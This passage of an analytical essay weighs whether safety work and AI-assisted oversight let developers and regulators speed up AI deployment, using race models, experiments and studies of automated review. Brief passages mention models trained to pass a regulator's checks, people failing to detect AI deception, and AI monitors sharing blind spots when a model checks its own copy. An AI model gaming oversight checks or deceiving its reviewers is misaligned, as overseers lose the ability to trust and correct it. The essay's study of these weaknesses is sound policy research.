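If capability is capped at C = 3, perhaps because anything beyond that would cost more than it earned, the developer behaves as before up to S = 4. Beyond that point, it wants more capability than the cap allows, so all further safety work raises the probability of survival, which reaches 0.69 at S = 8. Survival therefore falls and then rises as S increases. It passes 0.61 again at S = 6, but no finite amount of safety work returns it to 1, its value when the developer thought the system too dangerous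 to build.

| Safety work (S) | Survival, no ceiling | Survival, ceiling of 3 | Survival, ceiling of 3, developer believes S is double its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The last column covers a developer that always thinks S is twice its true value. It chooses C = 2S − k, which is too much, so survival is much lower when there is little safety work. Once the ceiling binds, the false belief does no further harm, because a developer with accurate beliefs would also be at the ceiling. Trammell shows that without a ceiling, a constant exaggeration like this lowers survival but never changes whether safety work raises or lowers it.

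A developer that overestimates the improvement itself faces a greater risk. Suppose S stays at 2, but the developer wrongly concludes from a new testing tool that it has risen to 4. The developer raises capability from 1 to 3, and the probability of survival drops from 0.61 to 0.22. If S really does rise from 2 to 4 but the developer doesn't notice, capability stays at 1 and the probability of survival rises to 0.78. Trammell therefore advises people who want to reduce risk to prefer safety work that looks less effective than it is, all else equal. That advice is awkward for a regulator, which has other reasons to report honestly on how well its tools work.

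### How far to trust the formula

The most important reply for AI is about restraint, which in the model is the distance between the ceiling and the C that the developer chooses. That distance is 2 at S = 2, and zero for a developer already at the ceiling. The commenter who saw no meaningful restraint in 2024 thought the world might continue at full speed until it ended in triumph or disaster. Trammell expected restraint, and compensation with it, to grow once developers could build systems with enormous rewards and large dangers. A lack of restraint is not reassuring in itself, because at S = 2 the world's chance of survival is 0.22 with a developer at the ceiling, compared with 0.61 with the restrained one.

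The same commenter also argued that much of what people call safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, helps developers form a shared view of the risk. This makes it less likely that one developer who sees little danger will press ahead while the others wait. Such work can help even when everyone is holding back.

These results depend partly on the survival formula. With the exponential, doubling S lets the developer have twice the C at the same chance of survival. Other formulas share this feature, including one that Trammell offers, P = S/(C + S), but working through that one gives a different pattern. The developer always gains by adding capability when S exceeds k, so it jumps from zero capability straight to the ceiling. With a ceiling of 3 and k = 1, survival falls from 1 to below 0.4 as soon as S passes 1, then climbs to 0.57 at S = 4 and 0.73 at S = 8. After the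 jump, the developer uses up none of any further safety gain because capability is already at the ceiling. Safety work can therefore bring a dangerous system into existence under both formulas, but the steady worsening from S = 2 to S = 4 comes from the exponential.

Some safety work instead reduces how much capability a developer must give up to make survival more likely. It makes a moderately capable system much safer but does little for the most capable one, so a developer that pushes ahead loses the benefit. Trammell recommends looking for such work. If a developer has fixed its plans before the safety work arrives, it can't offset the gain until it revises them, and everyone is safer in the meantime. Trammell thinks compensation is usually partial in practice, both for this reason and because many activities are already near their maximum level.

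Trammell's model also leaves out the possibility that success makes a developer more cautious, because its developer values the hundredth unit of capability as much as the first. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, treats a developer as trading usefulness against safety and notes that capability research can enlarge the safety budget when returns diminish. A company whose product is already very useful may give up some of that usefulness for safety more readily than a struggling one would. Redwood also warns that the usefulness a safety measure sacrifices is only one predictor of whether the measure is politically feasible.

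### A race between two

Competition gives AI developers a reason to want more capable systems, regardless of how much good those systems do. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built the safety-performance tradeoff model to study this in 2022. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into an interactive web app, introduces it with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems behave as intended, and every company learns of it, but some years later the systems on the market are just as risky as before.

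A safety breakthrough raises the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. The company could keep its performance the same and have a safer system, or keep the old level of risk and build a better-performing one. If its rival chooses performance, the safer company loses, so both use the gain to improve performance.

Two identical developers and Trammell's survival formula are enough to reproduce the result. Suppose the winner gets a fixed prize, provided that its system doesn't cause a catastrophe, and the loser gets nothing either way. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total capability. Developer 1 maximises

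exp(−C₁/S) × C₁/(C₁ + C₂)

and its best choice satisfies 1/C₁ − 1/(C₁ + C₂) = 1/S. Since the two are identical, C₁ = C₂, and the condition reduces to C = S/2. Survival is exp(−1/2), about 0.61, whatever the value of S. The offset share is exactly 100%. A developer without a rival could collect the same prize with a barely capable system and run almost no risk, so here the whole danger comes from the race.

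If both developers have a performance ceiling of 3, they reach it at S = 6. This ceiling is the tradeoff model's performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Safety work can grow sixfold from S = 1 to that point without raising survival at all. Further safety work does raise survival, to 0.69 at S = 8 and 0.88 at S = 24. Developers in a race can therefore use up all of a small safety improvement, but not all of a large one. Modeling Cooperation also concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, because such companies already operate at the boundary.

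The group puts two important caveats in footnotes. First, a safety gain can raise total risk in the full model, but only under restrictive assumptions about how the gain scales and how the race picks a winner, and the group thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. Second, the model leaves out safety work that moves the boundary itself. In the simplified race, if the same breakthrough that took S to 8 also raised the ceiling from 3 to 4, both developers would go to 4 and survival would drop back to 0.61. The group expects some compensation in that case, though probably less than when companies operate far from the boundary. Training models on human feedback may be one example of such work. It made models more reliable, and Trammell suggests that this may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. Others have asked whether it also helped create the capability.

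### What rivals know about each other

A race is more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, analyze this for two states competing to build a powerful military technology. Each state has a randomly determined research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins. A state's performance in the race falls linearly with its safety level. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing, if its rival wins safely. Both states get 0 if there is a disaster.

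The authors call the sensitivity of the result to small leads the decisiveness of the race. When two states know that they are equally capable, the payoffs imply that each chooses

safety = 2 / (decisiveness × enmity)

or 1 if that is smaller. With enmity at its maximum of 1, a race with decisiveness 2 is perfectly safe. At 4, safety is 0.5 and the world faces even odds of disaster. At 10, it is 0.2. Halving the enmity at decisiveness 4 restores full safety, since a state that can live with its rival's victory has less reason to gamble.

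States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. In an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge, but the side with the highest performance was certain to win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the same work by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, shows that this finding holds only when decisiveness is high. In less decisive races, public knowledge makes everyone safer.

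The Manhattan Project illustrates the danger of ignorance, since it favoured speed partly because Washington did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

This matters for oversight because an auditor with good AI tools will learn a lot about how the leading companies compare. Publishing those comparisons might calm a company with a comfortable lead, or show two companies that they are nearly tied. The model gives a reason to check how decisive the race is before publishing. It doesn't cover information on rivals' safety practices, which could have quite different effects.

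The size of the gap between competitors also matters. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a lagging state does not use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. In their related work, a wider gap raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser can affect safety. If the loser can also cause the disaster, each side's own care protects it less. This probably applies to AI, since companies in second and third place also release their models.

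### Cheaper computing

AI tools for oversight run on the same chips as the research that they are meant to check, so a fall in the price of computing helps both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask which side gains more. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance p and the odds of avoiding a disaster, s, are

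p = B × (computing for performance)^β

s = A × (computing for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the spending is, α and β measure how quickly safety and performance respond to more computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, that factor is about 0.71, so a 75% chance of avoiding disaster would fall to 68%. When θ is 0.5, the factor is 1.19, so doubling both makes the developer safer.

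The paper solves the full race numerically and finds the same dividing line. Among identical developers, more expensive computing raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that the difficulty of making a system safe grows faster than developers' ability to overcome it. There is little direct evidence on θ. The paper cites experiments in which performance on some safety benchmarks improved with scale in much the same way as capability did. This is encouraging about α, but a benchmark for today's models doesn't measure how hard it will be to secure much stronger ones.

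They also study subsidies to a single developer. A large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, since the favoured developer can win easily and spend the rest on safety. This result assumes that the size of the prize doesn't depend on performance. If the leader wants ever more capability for its own sake, it resembles Trammell's developer, and the subsidy could reduce risk less. Smaller subsidies often do harm, even when they go to the somewhat more productive or careful developer.

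A "more careful" developer here is one that believes A is low and safety is therefore expensive. A developer that thinks safety is cheap sees less need to spend on it. An AI tool that made safety look cheap could therefore lead companies to cut their own safety budgets. Trammell's formula deliberately excludes this crowding out.

### How many developers?

In the simplified race, survival becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. With n identical rivals, each chooses C = S × (1 − 1/n), and the probability of survival falls from 0.61 with two rivals to 0.51 with three and 0.41 with ten. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a richer model, in which companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work) divide limited resources between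 speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry moves faster and the chance of catastrophe, given that one of them succeeds, rises.

The paper identifies a critical number of companies, below which a company expects to benefit from achieving AGI. Above that number, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but companies race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would strike a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well hope to win. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also reduce the danger when there are fewer companies than the critical number, because some of the extra resources go into safety, but it increases the danger when there are more.

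By extension, that reversal applies to better oversight. If an outside regulator takes over tests that companies used to run themselves, each company has staff and computing power to use elsewhere. Companies would probably put some of these resources back into safety in a market with a few strong companies, but they would put more into speed in a crowded one.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reaches an apparently opposite result. In its model, players choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens all of them once it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless, plausibly because another rival reduces everyone's chance of the prize while the shared threat remains as large. In the Chicago model, new entrants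 instead spread a fixed pool of resources more thinly. Whether breaking up or merging AI companies would make them safer therefore depends on which model is closer to the truth, and nobody has settled that.

Polborn also finds that only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last. If that holds for AI companies, oversight that improves how the careful ones behave does little unless it also reaches the least careful one.

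All these models assume that winning is worth much more than coming second. Dung (2025) disputes this for states in *Against racing to AGI*. Dung argues that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage and that racing raises the risk of catastrophe by more than its advocates acknowledge, so cooperation would serve everyone better. If Dung is right, competitors should compensate less than the models predict. But competitors act on what they believe the prize is worth, so a company convinced that the winner will take everything will behave as the models describe even if it is wrong.

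According to the Chicago paper, a single company can still help if it can credibly commit to a slower and safer path. Its competitors should then slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may also support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to keep up.

### An experiment with a race

There is little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each took the role of a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and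 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all of their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

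The data supported neither of the two preregistered predictions. The first was that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they chose it 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. The second was that a person's attitude to risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but the data showed no such link. A 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, a modest increase that was barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons. That comparison is also weak because the 10% group played in a separate wave, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

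Although the experiment was not designed to measure risk compensation, its figures allow a rough estimate if the cut in maximum risk from 60% to 10% is treated as a safety improvement. A winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate faced a setback risk of about 33% before the cut and 6.4% after it. The risk after the cut would have been about 5.6% if behaviour had not changed, so the offset share is roughly 3%. For the cut from 90% to 60%, the offset share is about zero. Participants in this experiment, who were racing with money at stake, therefore kept nearly all of the safety gain.

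One reason may be that participants had so much to gain from a few Unsafe choices at any level of risk. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize by half a step and carries only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the 90% group. The expected payoff is about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. Because such a small lead wins everything, changing the maximum risk barely changes the incentive to play Unsafe. Another possible reason is that participants could choose only between Safe and Unsafe. A company with a better safeguard can build a more powerful system than it had ever considered, but these participants had no third option that the lower risk might have made attractive.

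The study's positive findings come from unplanned analyses. In the simpler regression, the odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, which fits the idea that developers match each other's risks. The planned regression, which allows for differences between pairs, gives a smaller effect that falls just short of significance. Part of the simpler regression's effect may therefore only reflect that some pairs were riskier than others from the start.

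The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is even weaker. Being ahead reduced Unsafe play only when both players had just played Safe, and this reduction was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that being ahead increased Unsafe play. A model in which strategies spread through a population by imitation best reproduced the pattern across the groups when it assumed a great deal of random behaviour.

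The experiment is more useful as a check on the theory than as a forecast, because it lasted about twenty minutes, the stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the winner. It shows that a race can produce much unsafe behaviour without much risk compensation. If companies are already taking most of the risks that the race rewards, they have little room to take more when the technology becomes safer, which agrees with the tradeoff model's result at the boundary.

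### When S is a regulator

In these models, S stands for work that makes a system less dangerous. Replacing it with outside oversight changes several assumptions.

Oversight lowers risk only if the overseer can act on what it finds. An agency that detects a dangerous capability but can neither block the release nor force a repair has not raised S, although its findings may still make the developer more cautious. If the agency can act, the price interpretation becomes doubtful. Doubling S in Trammell's formula makes twice the capability equally safe, but in the example of the regulator that cut its response time from six months to three, AI progress could speed up by only a third before the safety margin shrank. Tools that recognise known dangers may also work well on the next model and poorly on the one after. Such tools make moderate capability safer but do not make a great leap any safer,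 which should discourage compensation among developers who understand the tools' limits. Developers who don't understand them will overestimate S, like the developer that thinks S is 4 when it is 2.

The developer also no longer chooses C alone, because the regulator sets a maximum pace. The effect of a safety gain then depends on whether the regulator raises that maximum. If it stays at 3 while oversight improves from S = 4 to S = 8, survival rises from 0.47 to 0.69. If the regulator raises it to 6 because oversight is twice as good, the developer goes to 6 and survival is 0.47 again. The regulator's decision then produces full compensation even if the developer would have been willing to stay at 3.

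A regulator that uses AI to finish the same review in half the time has not raised S, because the review is faster but no more accurate. If the length of the review was what set the ceiling on C, the quicker review only raises that ceiling. With S = 2 and a ceiling of 0.5, survival is 0.78. Without the ceiling, the developer moves to C = 1 and survival falls to 0.61. There was no safety gain to use up, so the whole change is a loss, apart from any benefit of the extra capability.

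Trammell's assumption that the developer knows S is easier to relax for oversight than for safety research. A company has to know about a new training method to use it, whereas an outside monitor need not disclose how much it has improved. The assumption that the developer loses everything in a catastrophe is harder to justify. It fits a disaster that kills everyone, but a company may bear only a fraction of the harm from a serious cyberattack that its model made possible. Such a company already holds back less, so it is more dangerous at every level of oversight and has less restraint to give up when oversight improves.

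Finally, the race models assume that every competitor gets the safety gain at once. In practice, a regulator covers only the companies in its jurisdiction, and its reviews may delay them but not a foreign rival. Faster reviews would shorten that delay and could make a company more willing to submit to them. But the foreign rival gets none of the added protection, and if Polborn is right about the most reckless player, the rival's behaviour would still set the pace for the rest.

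## Which parts of oversight can AI speed up?

Overseeing a new AI model involves gathering information about it, testing it, judging whether it is safe enough, consulting the people it affects and giving them reasons, enforcing the decision, and learning from any harm that appears after release. AI tools speed up some of these steps far more than others. A regulator that allows faster deployment because it can now gather information and run tests faster is relying on the other steps to keep up.

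### Gathering information

At a 2026 conference, US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials estimated that staff used to spend about half their time collecting the guidance, regulatory history and company documents needed for a review. The law firm Skadden, which reported the remarks, writes that AI is sharply reducing this work.

A controlled experiment by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gives firmer numbers for a similar task. It tested a tool built for the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where staff check requests for default judgment, in which a creditor wins because the person sued never responded. Sixty-six law students reviewed debt cases, some of them with the tool, which recommended an answer on each legal requirement and cited the passages behind it. Students with the tool spent 25.9% less time per requirement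 on average and were 6.0% more accurate.

Reviewers gained most from AI when they had to search many pages for one fact. Errors about the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt, for example, fell by 62%. Tracing who had owned the debt since then takes more reasoning, and the time saved on it was smaller and not statistically significant.

If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then

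overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If gathering information takes half of an agency's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even instant gathering would only double the speed of the whole process.

A tenfold gain may also be too high an estimate. The students' time saving amounts to an overall speed-up of about 1.35 times. If they had spent half their time searching, the tool would have made searching only about twice as fast.

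### What happens when applications multiply

Suppose a hypothetical agency has 100 staff hours for each application and spends 50 on gathering and 50 on judgement. AI then cuts gathering to 5 hours, while staffing stays the same.

| Applications, compared with before | Staff hours per application | Gathering | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, no AI | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Same number, with AI | 100 | 5 | 95 |
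| 1.8 times as many, with AI | 55 | 5 | 50 |
| 4 times as many, with AI | 25 | 5 | 20 |

If applications rise 1.8-fold, judgement stays at 50 hours per application, and the agency has used the whole gain to handle more applications. If they quadruple, judgement falls to 20 hours per application. Without AI, the agency could not have handled the fourfold load, because the 25 hours available for each application would not cover the gathering. With AI it can issue four times as many decisions, but each gets 60% less judgement, which a count of decisions would not show. If the tools only doubled the speed of gathering, a fourfold load would leave no time for judgement.

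Reviewers may well receive more applications, because applicants can use AI too. Worledge and her co-authors expect debt buyers to use it to file more cases. An AI company that uses AI to write code and safety documents faster can likewise submit more models for review, and each may be harder to assess than the last.

### Testing

AI may help more with testing than with any other part of oversight, because software can run tests around the clock. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined AI reviewers that had to catch plausible but wrong fixes to software. In 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a fix, the reviewer backed the rejection with a concrete input and its output, or a command it had run and the result. A person can check such evidence much faster than a general opinion.

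AI also runs checks that people would skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists evaluated AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the papers' code, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened it. In these cases AI made the review more thorough, which is a better reason for confidence than speed alone.

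*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) notes that AI can draft tests earlier than people would, but warns that the tests may cover little of importance unless people also review them. In *Broken by Default* (2026), AI models reviewed code of their own that a theorem prover had shown to be insecure, and recognised the flaw in 70 of 89 cases. That rate is useful for a first pass, but an overseer who relied on it alone would clear the other 19.

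Some tests are also slow for reasons unrelated to staffing. For example, faster computers cannot show how people will use a model after six months of practice. Someone also has to decide what to test for and how much danger is too much.

### Judgement and over-reliance

Steven Musser, an FDA official who took part in the same conference, pointed out that AI does not assess the quality of scientific evidence. A tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without evaluating which were well designed. A person still has to judge the studies, and a reviewer who already has an AI's answer may do less of that.

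Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people and AI together oversee better than AI alone. On questions where an AI model had little confidence in its answer, unaided people were right 28.4% of the time. When they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, they were right 38.3% of the time, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Nearly all of the improvement came from questions where the suggestions were correct. Where the model was wrong, the improvement was not statistically significant, so people rarely gained by catching the model's mistakes.

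The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller tasks and giving people the parts where the model was least sure. This helped with reading long texts and searching for facts, but not at all with detecting deception. The researchers suspect that splitting up a conversation directs attention to its subject and away from whether the AI is acting deceptively. The participants were members of the public, not trained inspectors, and the model was fairly small, so the exact figures won't carry over to a regulator. The failure on deception is still worrying, because deception is one of the things that overseers of advanced AI most need to detect.

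Professional training reduces over-reliance but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This was a harsh test, because the readers first saw ten correct suggestions, to win their trust, and then wrong ones in 12 of 40 cases. But a regulator may well end up using an equally misleading tool if developers have trained their models to pass the tool's checks.

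According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. In the court experiment, the students accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most, probably in part because each came with a quotation they could look up. A claim that a model will not pursue hidden goals cannot be checked this way.

Over time, people who rely on AI may also lose the skill to check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that after one group of doctors began using AI in colonoscopies, their detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial of 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, found no significant loss of skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and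 Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new software library understood the library less well. Learning with AI from the start may therefore harm skills more than adding AI once they are established, though the evidence is too thin to be sure. An agency would notice any such loss late, when its experienced staff retire.

### Shared blind spots

A regulator could ask a second AI to check the first, or use several AI systems and trust what they agree on. This works well only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI judges that picked the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between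 their errors was 0.56.

The researchers use the average correlation between judges to calculate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. They divide the number of judges, *n*, by 1 + (n − 1) × the average correlation. Three judges with an average correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3/2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges.

Suppose a developer's AI monitor misses 10% of a new model's dangerous behaviours, and the regulator's AI also misses 10%. If their misses were independent, 1% of the behaviours would get past both. With a correlation of 0.56, about 6% would. An overseer who multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the share missed by both by a factor of six, and might allow faster deployment because of a safety gain that was mostly not real.

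Picking the better response is a different task from finding dangerous behaviour, so models' errors could be more or less correlated on the second task. But forecasting also shows a high correlation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of about 0.77 between the errors of three AI models, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The problem is likely to be worst when a model checks a copy of itself. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff now have little choice but to ask one copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, to read another copy's output.

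Mixing models helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker, freely available models to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so an overseer may have to accept slightly more errors to get more varied ones. People also add variety if they form a view before seeing the AI's. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) warns that reviewers who work from AI suggestions may converge on the same opinions even though a person signs every review.

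### Code review at one company

The staff-hours example assumed that people would respond to rising volume by spending less time on each decision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within twelve months. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the codebase. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

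The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it also had more developers, so the total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
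| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. Careful human review stayed roughly constant, and the company handled the extra volume through silent approvals and automated review.

Quality did not visibly suffer. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review may have made up for the lost human attention. He et al. claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, because their measures miss undiscovered defects, serious incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The data also come from a single company, which did not limit spending on AI tools and whose developers chose when to start using them.

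At this company, automated review overtook human review within months of the new target, when output was climbing and reviewers were falling behind. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggests that a growing volume of code may push developers towards AI review, rather than the reverse. If the same holds for regulators, the argument that AI-assisted oversight permits faster deployment may be backwards, because people may adopt such oversight to cope with deployment that has already sped up.

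Human review seems to be declining elsewhere too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular open-source projects, although maintainers may have looked at them without leaving a record. Bodkin and colleagues found that human review comments per line of code had declined in leading open-source AI projects.

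### Can AI make judgement deeper?

A defender of AI-assisted oversight can reply that overworked officials already exercise little judgement, so AI has little to take away. The Los Angeles court's attorneys, for example, had about four minutes for each debt case, and cases averaged about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% should have been refused outright. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none, though six had defects that warranted outright refusal.

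Even the students without the AI tool, who had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, rejected more of the defective cases than the court had. The extra time and clear structure apparently improved their decisions. The students with the tool did better still, gaining more from following correct recommendations than they lost from following wrong ones. Several judges are also considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, even though it would require more manual review, and a good tool would make that extra work more manageable.

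AI help doesn't always replace a professional's own thinking. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped patients move from a general practice to a specialist. The clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were not detectably different from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying its assessment. In the *Level Up!* survey, a quarter of developers used AI to decide which changes most deserved their attention.

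I find this reply convincing about what AI can do for a fixed caseload.

If applications don't rise, AI gives the illustrative agency 95 hours of judgement for each case instead of 50. If applications rise by half, it still has about 62, so some extra speed is compatible with better judgement. But the benefit shrinks as applications increase, and it disappears when they reach 1.8 times the old number. Whoever sets the permitted pace therefore also decides how much of the freed time goes into judgement.

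### Reasons, hearings and enforcement

Legitimacy also limits speed, because people outside the agency need time to take part. An agency can use AI to sort thousands of public comments in an afternoon, as the FDA has begun to do, but the people who write them still need weeks to learn of a proposal, understand it and agree on a response. Someone who appeals needs time to find a lawyer and prepare a case. AI may help these people too, though a well-funded company will probably benefit sooner than a residents' group.

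Delay also protects developers and the people who bear the risk unequally. A developer has a strong reason to appeal if the regulator blocks its model, but no reason to contest a quick approval. The people who bear the risk may not hear of the approval until the model is in use. When nobody contests a decision, much depends on the reviewer, as the default judgment cases show. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond, so the staff's four minutes of review are nearly the only protection the rest have against a wrong decision.

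AI can produce text almost instantly, but giving reasons for a decision takes more than text. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that a record containing only "accept" or "reject" cannot distinguish real scrutiny from rubber-stamping. A fluent AI-written explanation could make rubber-stamping even harder to detect, unless the official who signs it can defend it. Skadden already advises drug companies to check the FDA's enforcement letters for signs of AI analysis that no person has reviewed. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question AI researchers about their own work, without AI help, and that the researchers be able to appeal against a failing grade.

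The law in many places requires a person to be involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites European rules that provide for human intervention in automated decisions and human oversight of high-risk AI systems. It argues that such oversight works only if reviewers know that they may override the machine and suffer no career penalty for doing so, even where managers measure them by throughput. An official with 20 hours per case and a queue of applications may have the legal power to disagree with the AI but little practical chance to use it.

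Research on procedural justice has long found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they had a chance to speak and they think the process was fair. It is less clear how far this holds when officials make decisions with AI. Worledge and colleagues found that their tool was about equally accurate whatever race or gender a defendant's name suggested. That is good evidence of equal treatment, but no defendants took part in the experiment, so it cannot show whether they would accept the outcome.

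Regulators also need legal powers before they can enforce rules. *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), by the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes plans to use AI agents as a "first responder" to possible market abuse.

 

Finding abuse sooner is valuable, but Rathi recalls that "buy now, pay later" lending took about six years to come under the agency's formal supervision, although the agency used its existing powers to intervene earlier. AI can draft a rule in minutes, but a legislature still has to approve it.

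### Harm that appears after release

Some faults appear only once people use a system. AI can search incident reports faster, and the FDA uses it to search reports of side effects, but it cannot find a harm that has not yet happened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overseers who review only overall performance can cover many more decisions but notice harm to individuals late.

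Release speed multiplies the cost of this delay. Suppose developers release one unit of new AI systems each month, and all of them share a fault that takes six months to cause visible harm. Overseers then need another six months to review the problem and order a correction. Until they do, every new release carries the same fault, so

exposure before correction = pace × (months until harm appears + months of review)

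Exposure is initially 1 × (6 + 6), or 12 units. AI then cuts the review from six months to one, and regulators allow the pace to double because oversight is faster. Exposure rises to 2 × (6 + 1), or 14 units, so more faulty systems are in use than before.

If the pace had stayed the same, exposure would have fallen to 7 units. The offset share is therefore (14 − 7)/(12 − 7), or 140%, so the faster review has backfired. The pace could have risen by only about 70% before exposure returned to 12. Even with instant review, doubling the pace would have been no safer than the starting point, because the six months before the harm appeared would still have produced 12 units.

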